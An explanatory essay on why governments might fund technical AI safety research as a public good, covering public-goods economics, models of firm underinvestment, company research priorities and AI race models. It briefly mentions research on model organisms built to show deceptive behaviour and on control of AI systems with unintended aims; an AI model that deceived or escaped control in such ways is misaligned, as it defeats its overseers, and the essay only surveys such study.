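# Government funding for technical AI safety research as a public good

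## What is the public-good case for funding AI safety research?

Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, and to detect and limit harm when they do not. Interpretability research, for example, tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers also filter training data so that a model does not learn, for instance, information useful for a biological attack. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Examples include inference-time scaling, in which developers let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, and post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks after its initial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe all four examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than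 30 countries and international organisations. Many projects fall somewhere between safety and capability research.

AI companies fund both safety research and other AI research, but the argument for government funding concerns safety research in particular. A finding that makes one company's systems safer can make every company's systems safer, and many of the people it protects are not customers of the company that paid for it. A company that considers only its own profits will therefore fund less safety research than society would want. Economists have made the same argument about science in general since the 1950s.

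### Public goods, club goods and private goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A private good is both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice: if Bob eats it, Sally cannot. A club good is excludable but non-rival, like a film in a half-empty cinema. A public good is neither rival nor easily excludable. National defence and street lighting are the usual examples. "Public" here describes how people can use the good, regardless of who pays for it.

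AI safety work involves goods of several types:

| | Owner can keep others out | Owner cannot easily keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a researcher's working hours, time on a computing cluster | Common-pool resource: fish stocks (no close AI safety case) |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a monitoring tool that a vendor licenses to subscribers | Public good: a published safety method |

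In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between the inputs and outputs of safety research. Computing power, money and specialised talent are rival and excludable, but the knowledge they help produce often has the character of a public good. Blomquist and colleagues expect this knowledge to influence practice across the field, where open preprints and open-source code have been the norm, although patents and secrecy may restrict it for a while.

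A club good can become a public good, and the reverse. Radio was a public good until broadcasters found ways to exclude listeners who had not paid. A developer that discovers a better way to monitor its models can keep the method in-house, and rivals will go without it for a time. If a funder pays for the same discovery on condition that the researchers publish it, the discovery is a public good from the first day. The terms of a grant therefore partly determine whether safety knowledge is public, and a government that funded safety research but let the recipient keep the results secret would lose much of the benefit expected from a public good.

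An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Pollution is the standard example of a harmful externality, while a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard creates a helpful one. A spillover is a helpful externality of research, in which one party's work benefits others who did not pay for it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998), spillovers raise society's return on research without raising the return to the firm that did it.

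### Nelson and Arrow on why firms buy too little research

Two economists connected with the RAND Corporation, Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, set out the case for public research funding that most later writers have followed. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Nelson argued that a firm will pay for research only up to the value it expects to capture. It may capture most of the value of applied research on its own product, but the results of basic research are hard to foresee, arrive late, often cannot be patented, and may be useful in an industry where the firm sells nothing. Nelson noted Du Pont as an exception. It could let a chemist explore a new field, in work that eventually led to nylon, because it sold so many chemical products that almost any breakthrough would probably be worth something to it. A large AI developer whose models are used in every kind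 of work looks more like Du Pont than like a narrow firm, which is a reason to expect it to fund some open-ended safety research itself.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why a market economy will underinvest in research. First, research is risky, and no insurer will cover a failed project because doing so would remove the incentive to succeed. Second, the researcher can capture only part of the research's value. Third, information has increasing returns in use, because once it exists, serving a thousand users costs hardly more than serving one.

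Copying is only one reason discoverers struggle to capture the value of their findings. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. Staff also take what they know to new employers. Even a perfect patent office would struggle to charge everyone who benefits from a discovery. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer, as should any inventor whom the finding prompts to test related metals, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, because its results are mostly used in further research.

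Stronger property rights do not solve the problem. Serving an extra user costs almost nothing, so the efficient price of existing knowledge is close to zero, but at a price of zero nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. A patent restores the incentive but excludes some users who would have benefited. When the patent covers a new alloy, the loss is some forgone products, but a developer that declines to pay for a licence to a safety method keeps running less safe systems, and other people bear part of the risk. Arrow concluded that society would get the right amount of research only if a government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, financed it.

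*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) fitted a model of basic and applied research to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. It estimated that firms fail to take into account 68 percent of the spillovers from basic research to other industries. In the model, firms already do too much applied research, and a uniform research subsidy mostly adds to it. The best policy that distinguished the two would subsidise basic research at 49 percent and applied research at 11 percent. These estimates come from a model of French industry, so they don't establish the corresponding share for AI safety. The result about uniform subsidies is more useful, because it suggests that a government that subsidised AI research in general, hoping that some of it would be safety research, could easily end up paying for product work that companies were already overdoing.

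Nelson later found the market-failure argument too narrow. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of his 1959 paper but objected to treating universities as a fix for market failure. He argued that universities make findings fully public, which firms do badly. He also no longer believed that basic researchers work with no application in mind. In many fields, including computer science, they seek deep understanding because they have been unable to solve a practical problem. Much safety research fits that description, since the researchers study systems that companies want to sell. Private funders therefore have more reason to support it than the pure science described in the 1959 paper, and they will pay for some of it.

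### Samuelson's condition, with numbers

Nelson and Arrow explain why there will be too little. Paul Samuelson had already given the condition for the right amount, in a 1954 paper that took, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, remarks, just two and a half pages. With a private good, each buyer compares the benefit of one more unit with its cost. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so the benefits add up:

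MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, or the most that person would give up for one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. If the sum on the left is larger than the cost, everyone could be better off with more of the good. If it is smaller, there is already too much. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* illustrate this with two flatmates, who should rent a larger flat as long as the amounts they would each give up for another square foot add up to more than the extra rent. They also give a version for yes-or-no decisions, in which people should buy a car, for example, if the total they would all be willing to pay exceeds the price.

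A safety method is more like the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method costs 30 to develop. It is worth 12 to each of three AI developers, because they have fewer failures and their customers trust them more, and 90 to the public, because it prevents harm.

| Who decides | Benefit counted | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 12 | 30 | −18 |
| Three developers jointly | 36 | 30 | 6 |
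| Society | 126 | 30 | 96 |
| Society, once a fourth developer arrives | 138 | 30 | 108 |

No developer pays for the method alone. All three would gain by splitting the cost, since each would pay 10 for something worth 12 to it. But their total surplus would be only 6, which legal fees could use up, and the deal fails if any one of them claims that the method is worth only 9 to it. The developers don't consider the 90 that goes to the public when they negotiate.

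The fourth developer, which arrives after the work is done, gains 12 at no further cost. That is a pure gain for society, and charging the newcomer would only risk keeping the method out of its systems. But if the original three expect a fourth and can wait for it, any three of the four can cover the cost, so each would rather stay out and gain 12 than contribute and gain 2. Economists call this free-riding, and if enough firms try it, nobody develops the method.

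A government can avoid these problems by paying the 30 itself. It should still ask what the developers would have done without the grant. If the three were about to sign their agreement, the grant shifts the cost to taxpayers and produces no extra safety.

Kiesling (2006) argues that economists are wrong to infer from the public-good label that markets must underprovide. She says a party will provide the good if its own benefit exceeds the cost, and asks, "If others derive benefit and free ride on you, so what?" For a single yes-or-no project, she is right. If one developer's benefit rose from 12 to 35, it would pay the full cost of 30 itself, and the public would get its benefit of 90 for free.

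AI companies already employ safety teams, but this does not refute the public-good argument, which is that firms will fund too little safety research, not that they will fund none. At Samuelson's efficient amount, everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. If anyone else still gains at that point, the paying firm's own marginal benefit is below the cost, so the firm will have stopped earlier. The National Academies' *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research* says that economists do not claim basic research would cease without public support, only that there would not be enough of it. The existence of company safety teams does shift attention to which projects they leave undone.

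### Market failure in AI

The 90 in the example comes from a different market failure from the one Arrow studied, which is that research helps rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe how AI products can harm bystanders. They write that when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, private actors have less reason to invest in safety, and companies may lack sufficient incentive to fund research that would reduce those harms. Their example is an AI system that lets someone make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product.

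The two failures call for different remedies. Suppose courts made each of the three developers liable for a third of the public's 90. Each would then value the method at 42 and would pay 30 for it if it had to, though it would still prefer that a rival paid. Liability that strict would achieve much of what a grant would. Bengio and colleagues are unsure that existing law can impose it, since victims often cannot trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. They make no policy recommendations, and their account does not show that grants are the better remedy, but it does mean that the case for grants is stronger where liability is weak.

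They add that competition penalises caution. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face similar pressure. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence so far on how well these work over the long term. However, the National Academies describe how firms racing to market can spend too much on research, because arriving six months early is worth far more to the winner than to consumers. Companies could therefore do too much AI research overall but too little safety research.

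### The argument in six premises

Put together, the case for public grants needs all of the following:

1. Safety knowledge is widely usable. Once one group has it, others can use it at little extra cost.
2. Private developers underfund it, because they count only their own benefit.
3. A race between developers widens the gap, because delay costs each of them its position.
4. Public grants add safety research that would not otherwise happen.
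5. Developers use the results, and so do new entrants, the firms that start to develop advanced AI after others have established themselves.
6. The risk of serious harm falls as a result.

Nelson and Arrow support the first two premises, and measurements from other fields suggest that the gap can be large. This work gives much less support to the other premises. Some writers reject the fourth premise outright. Terence Kealey, whose 1996 book is the subject of *A Science Funding Contrarian* in Issues in Science and Technology, holds that science would do better without government support. The sixth premise is where safety research differs most from the research economists usually study. If a public laboratory finds a cheaper way to make steel, buyers of steel gain, and hardly anything they do in response will undo that gain. But if it finds a cheaper way to make AI systems safe, developers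 may use the savings to move faster, which would undo some of the gain in safety.

The later premises also affect the arithmetic. If the method in the example has an even chance of working, and weak adoption then halves the benefit, the expected gain falls from 126 to 31.5, against a cost of 30. This turns an apparently easy choice into a marginal one, even if everyone accepts that safety knowledge is a public good.

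### What "global" adds

A global public good is one whose benefits cross borders. The free-rider problem then reappears among states, and there is no world government to tax them. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways of supplying such goods. Some depend on everyone's combined effort, as with phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some depend on the weakest link, as with disease surveillance, where one gap endangers everybody. Others need a single best shot, a breakthrough that everyone can use once somebody has made it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that advances in robustness or in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) might be best-shot goods. AI Impacts (2016) had earlier classified the technical problems of AI safety as best-shot goods, and restraint in a race as a good that depends on several countries all holding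 back.

This is encouraging for research funding, because a single best shot needs only one payer, and one large country may gain enough to fund it alone. In the example, a country that is home to all three developers and receives a third of the public benefit gains 66 from spending 30, so it does not need a treaty. Adoption is harder. Unsafe development anywhere can create risk for everyone, so adoption is a weakest-link problem, and a government that funds the research cannot make every developer in the world apply it. The government also may not want to share the research with a rival state if the same work also advances capabilities.

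Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility that people now reasonably assign to the leading developers and the states that host them, by spreading it over everyone. The label could also discourage companies from investing, if they come to expect that they will bear the costs and have to share the results. This is a good warning, but it counts against careless use of the label more than against grants, because a government can fund safety research without taking over responsibility for unsafe systems. It can fund research on monitoring, for example, and still require developers to monitor. The developers with the most capable systems usually know most about how those systems fail, so they should keep that duty and pay at least part of the cost.

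## Which safety research would companies pay for without public money?

Nelson thought a company would pay no more for research than the value it expects to keep. That value is most of the total for some safety projects and close to nothing for others.

| Research | What the company gets back | What goes to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and refusal training | A better product and fewer embarrassing failures | Some protection for bystanders |
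| Methods the company keeps secret | A safer product and a lead over rivals | Some protection for bystanders |
| Methods the company publishes | Reputation, recruits and some influence over rules | Free use of the method by rivals and new entrants |
| Basic work with no product in sight | Little that it can predict | Nearly all of the value |

### Reliability and refusal training

Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models reliable and train them to refuse harmful requests. Developers often do both with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those the raters prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes models much more helpful and less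 likely to offend customers. A company that improves the technique can expect to recover much of the cost through sales.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a similar point about hallucinations, which are invented claims that a model presents as fact. They put customers off, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Trout calls failures that hurt the customer product accidents, and failures that hurt third parties non-product accidents. Customers can leave a company whose product fails them, so competition provides some of the incentive for safety that liability would otherwise have to provide. Competition gives developers much less incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe, because they can hardly show customers that they have made one less likely.

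Customers also differ in how much safety they demand. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, expects governments and businesses to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often know little about a product's risks and do not bear all of them. When an AI company uses its models internally, there is no outside customer to demand safety, and CNAS warns that governments may struggle to manage the risks. Even a cautious business mostly wants to protect itself. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger plan a cyberattack.

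### Secret and published methods

Companies publish a good deal of safety research, even though this gives their methods to rivals. Delaney and colleagues suggest that they do so partly because impressive interpretability work helps them hire technical staff, and because developing their own safety tests can help them influence the ones regulators adopt. Through these rewards a company receives only part of a method's value, and the rewards favour research that reflects well on the company.

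Several kinds of safety work are only partly public goods. A developer can stop rivals from using its monitoring tool by keeping it secret, but if the tool prevents an accident, it can't exclude the bystanders who would have been hurt from that benefit. Because those bystanders don't pay for the protection, the developer will tend to spend too little on the tool, even though rivals can't copy it.

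Publishing a method can make it less valuable. Delaney and colleagues note that research on robustness, which aims to keep a system working properly on unusual or hostile inputs, may help the attackers it is meant to stop. Knowledge is usually non-rival, but a filter may become less useful to the defender once an attacker learns how it works. A funder might do better to share such results privately among developers, which would make the results a club good.

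Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare their models, look more like textbook public goods. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a public benchmark is non-rival and non-excludable, and that private firms will therefore produce too few good ones. However, models improve until a benchmark's questions no longer separate them, and Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) add in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the next model's training data will almost certainly include the test data. A funder would therefore have to keep paying for new questions. Public money may also be justified where companies already pay, because a company has an incentive to write tests that its own models will pass, as Delaney and colleagues observe.

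Some public findings can be applied only by frontier labs, which train the most capable models. These findings are still public goods, though they have few direct users. A handful of labs might find it easier to share the cost than a hundred firms would, but they would still ignore the benefit to the public when deciding how much to spend. Outsiders also struggle to produce such findings because they cannot experiment freely on models that the labs keep closed. *Position* (2025) proposes that governments require each lab to release a small open "analog" model alongside every frontier model. It estimates that this would require one extra run of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Grants to outside researchers would then be more productive if findings on the small model carried over to the large one. That seems least likely for behaviour that appears only in the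 most capable models, which includes some of the behaviour that safety researchers most want to study.

### Tsoy's model of everyday safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much companies will spend on safety when they care only about profit. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms lose money when this happens, through damage to their reputation or through penalties. Both the provider and the firms can reduce the number of accidents by collecting more safety data and training the model on it. They make their decisions in this order:

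1. The provider chooses how much safety data to collect.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

c = a + b / (effective safety data)^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b sets the size of the extra cost from accidents, and β determines how quickly that extra cost falls as the data grow. If β is 0.5, for example, a firm needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs.

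The provider's data are less relevant to any particular firm than the firm's own, so Tsoy discounts them:

effective safety data = k + (n + 1)^ρ

The firm collects k examples, the provider collects n, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, about 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own. But unlike the agency's own examples, the provider's help every firm at once.

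Tsoy solves the model by working backwards from the last decision. Each firm has a target for its effective safety data, equal to (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of one more example and A is how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. After counting what the provider has supplied, the firm collects just enough to reach the target, or nothing if the provider has already reached it.

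Competition raises this target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it expands and takes customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. If there are three firms, β is 0.5, and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale, the paper's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 40 percent more effective safety data than would maximise their joint profit.

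In the same example, the firms' target is still about 11 percent below the level that would maximise profits and consumers' gains together, so it is not too high for society. Firms overshoot that level only when enough of them sell similar products. Stronger competition doesn't always mean more safety, because adding firms lowers each one's target. Each firm sells less and so gains less from a lower unit cost.

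The provider pays for its safety data before it negotiates fees with the firms. Because it can't recover that money, the firms have no need to cover the cost, and the provider receives only a share of the value that its safety work creates for them. That share is half if the two sides have equal bargaining power and the firms pay by subscription. If ρ is also 0.5 and the firms are still adding data of their own, the provider collects only about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they all paid it to collect more, but each negotiates separately.

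As long as the firms make up the shortfall, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without reducing it. Underinvestment reduces safety only where the provider should go beyond the firms' own target. As a result, Tsoy finds, a subsidy to the firms raises total safety if they are still collecting data, and a subsidy to the provider raises it if the firms have stopped.

The model covers everyday errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. Tsoy assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as developers add data, but there is no good reason to expect that of an event that has never happened. In the model, a firm also counts only the harm that comes back to it as lost reputation or penalties, and it invests only by collecting more data for existing techniques. The model therefore gives good reason to expect companies to pay for much ordinary reliability work, but it does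 not cover research into new techniques.

### Fixed costs and spillovers in exploratory research

Discovery is harder to finance because most of the cost comes at the start and rivals can use the result. Trout argues that companies undersupply exploratory safety research for these reasons.

The upfront cost of safety research can deter companies even when the research would save the market more than it costs. In an invented example, a project costs 60 and then saves 1 in accident costs on every unit a company sells. A monopolist that sells 100 units saves 100, so it will pay for the project. If four competitors sell 30 units each, the project would save each of them only 30, so none of them starts it, although it would save 120 across the market. Spillovers weaken the incentive further, because a company that did pay the 60 would have to compete with three others that got the same savings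 for nothing.

Trout says that much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies have already refined extensively. But many experts doubt that such improvements will be enough for more capable systems. Some want to build AI in a fundamentally different way, for example with mathematical guarantees of safety, which would require scientific breakthroughs. Trout adds that nobody knows how much of each kind of research will be needed to make AI safe.

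Economic theory doesn't always predict that companies will spend too little on research. Firms racing to be first may spend too much when spillovers are small. The evidence from pollution control in Trout's review is also mixed. One study found that firms in concentrated industries invested more, but later work contradicted it. The argument that companies will undersupply safety research is strongest where a finding is easy to copy and protects people who are not customers.

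For AI itself, Trout relies partly on a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts said society should prioritise safety research more or much more. Fewer people chose "much more" when the question listed work on biased AI as an example of safety research. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but it could also mean respondents considered bias less important. Either way, the survey measures researchers' opinions rather than the size of the shortfall. Trout regards public grants as essential for such research and suggests insurers as another possible source of funding.

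### Private and social returns to research

Economists have measured the gap between private and social returns for research in general. The best-known estimate comes from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which examined how US firms' research affected other firms in the 1980s and 1990s. A firm's research tends to help firms working on similar technology, because its ideas spread, and to hurt firms selling similar products, because it takes away their customers. The study used changes in tax incentives for research to distinguish these effects from coincidence.

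The helpful effect was much larger. The estimated return was about 55 percent for society and about 21 percent for the firm itself. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the analysis into the 2010s and estimated that social returns were about four times private returns.

These figures show that a large gap is normal, but they are averages over many industries, and most of the research was meant to improve products. They also measure what firms produce, so they leave out the benefit of preventing accidents that would hurt bystanders. The gap for AI safety research could easily be larger on average. It is probably smaller for reliability training, where customers pay for much of the benefit, and larger for basic work. There seem to be no comparable estimates for AI safety research.

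### What companies work on

It is hard to find out how much AI companies spend on safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. OpenAI later disbanded the team doing that work, as Trout reports. In Gan's model, a lab initially gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety, but this figure is an assumption. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, so even a published budget would need checking.

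Publication counts are an unreliable measure of how much of a lab's research is about safety. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* looked at posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to 2025, and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers objected that the count had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. They also pointed out that labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. If a lab keeps most of its capability research secret, safety will make up a larger share of its publications than of its work.

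The topics that companies choose are more informative. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 percent of them, interpretability for 24 percent, robustness for 13 percent and safety evaluations for 11 percent. They then considered whether each area would improve a company's reputation, help it to comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three areas that companies had little reason to take up:

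- **Safety by design** (two papers) looks for ways of building AI that are safer from the start. It is a long-term bet and would not improve current products.
- **Model organisms of misalignment** (one paper) are simple systems that researchers deliberately build to show deception or other worrying behaviour. Such work could alarm the public, and a company that knows how its product might fail is easier to sue for negligence.
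- **Multi-agent safety** (no papers) concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say which company is to blame.

As model organisms show, research can have negative value for the company that pays for it, even when it is useful to everyone else. But incentives alone don't determine what companies study. Anthropic's researchers pioneered work on model organisms, and the posts missing from the later count included one on replicating a model organism. The review also missed some relevant work by Google DeepMind on interactions between AI systems, partly because the titles didn't contain the review's search terms.

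In a wider count, Strauss and colleagues found 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and 795 from six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of all the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medical use, misinformation or persuasion. Just six dealt with how AI influences people's behaviour, and none of those covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) likewise argues that technical research overlooks addiction and the loss of skills.

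Strauss and colleagues partly blame commercial incentives. A company's records of how people use its products could reveal harms for which it might be liable, so the companies with the best data have the least reason to publish research on it. This is plausible, especially for addiction, since an addictive product may earn more. But the universities did little better, with 6 percent of their papers in the same high-risk areas. Safety also made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). Outside researchers often lack the data they need, and a grant wouldn't give them access to a company's records.

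Newer counts cover the whole field, including universities and non-profit groups. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* classified every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for one conference that had not yet taken place. It found 2,328 safety papers, including 657 on interpretability, 45 on multi-agent safety, nine on control and only five on model organisms. Control research tries to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it has aims its developer did not intend. These numbers leave out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

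Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted papers at ten conferences. Agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation rigorously, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. These shares work out at about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. The topic's share fell because other safety research at these conferences grew much faster.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities should do work that is too speculative or too long-term to appeal to shareholders. The conference counts suggest that they won't do so automatically, since the most popular topics across the field are much the same as those at the companies. A government that offered money for AI safety without naming topics might just get more interpretability papers, so it would have to specify the topics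 it wanted and judge whether they were promising. Delaney and colleagues note that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of agent foundations, moved away from that research because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

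## Why would a race make developers spend too little on safety?

Safety work takes time as well as money, and in a race a developer that delays a release can lose customers. This pressure would exist even if safety research had no spillovers, so it adds to the shortfall Nelson and Arrow described.

A developer in a race has two reasons to spend too little on safety. It bears only part of the harm it risks, and it may lose to a rival if it slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of testing would prevent harm worth 50, of which 10 would fall on the developer, and that the delay would cost the developer 5. Without rivals, the developer would do the testing, because 10 is more than 5. If a rival could use that month to take customers worth 20, the developer's cost would rise to 25 and it would skip the testing. Society would still benefit from the testing, which would prevent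 harm worth 50 and still cost society only 5, because the 20 just moves from one company to another.

Either cause alone can be enough. A developer that bore only 3 of the 50 in harm would skip the test even without a rival, and one that bore all 50 would run it despite the race. Liability addresses the first cause, and an agreement that slows every developer addresses the second. A grant that pays for the testers addresses neither. It may make the test quicker or more informative, but the developer still has to wait for the results.

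*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a whole industry hurries, researchers have less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before the next arrives, and that fierce competition draws people and computing power towards capability research.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

The first formal model of an AI race came from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, on these assumptions:

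- Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
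- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If every team took full precautions, the most capable team would still win and there would be no disaster. All of the risk in the model comes from teams trying to get ahead of each other.

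Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now more likely to fail if it does, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

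s = μ/(en)

If the right-hand side is above 1, the team takes full precautions. With two teams and e = μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If μ is 2 instead, neither team cuts safety.

The result that drew most attention concerns what teams know. This table applies the report's formulas to two teams with μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
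|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer safety precautions if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader skimps on safety if the second team is close behind. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the highest level at which the second team would not gain by choosing a lower one. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

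Armstrong and colleagues found that a race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own. They also suggested steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains a team little, which a public funder could try to do.

### Does it help to know how far ahead rivals are?

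In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that a lead only raises the probability of winning. The paper calls a race more decisive if a small lead raises that probability more, and it finds that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the paper's model, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close may cut corners to win.

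*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, reports that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public information is often safer. With public information, most competitors in these races have little to gain from cutting corners and invest more in safety, while competitors who can't see where they stand keep taking risks.

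The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the race becomes riskier for two reasons. Overall safety depends on everyone's precautions, so each competitor can free-ride on the others. The losers also tend to be the weaker competitors, who take fewer precautions.

It is hard to say whether AI is a highly decisive race. Several companies sell similar models at the same time, which suggests that a small lead doesn't decide the race. A developer that expects AI to speed up its own research might disagree, because a small lead could then grow. The question matters to a government that funds safety research because much of that research tests what models can do, and the published results show rivals how close they are.

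### What a month of delay costs a racing lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two causes of underinvestment. Armstrong and colleagues did not say how large each one is. Gan's model follows several labs through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research.

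In this model, safety research always gets 5 percent of a lab's computing power, so labs give it too little time rather than too little money. A year of safety research at that rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer there, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it. If safety research taught the labs nothing, they would have no reason to slow down.

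A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and an earlier arrival improves its chances. Gan's condition for delay uses five symbols:

- **V** is the value of a month, or how much cumulative hazard falls if every lab takes one month longer. Cumulative hazard adds up the danger over the whole period.
- **N** is the number of labs.
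- **r** is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later.
- **κ** (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- **π** (pi) is the prize's share of what the whole industry will be worth at the end. Each lab keeps an equal part of the rest, whoever wins.

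Now suppose the labs are level and one of them considers taking a month longer.

1. Its delay lowers the shared hazard by V/N, which raises the expected value of its stake by the same proportion. Every other lab gets the same protection, but the lab doesn't count that.
2. Waiting costs it r.
3. Its chance of winning the prize is 1/N, and the delay lowers this by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). The prize is worth Nπ times the lab's expected stake, so the lab loses κ(N − 1)π/N of that stake.
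4. Delay is worthwhile if V/N is more than r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of the prize changes. The full V counts, and delay is worthwhile whenever V is greater than r.

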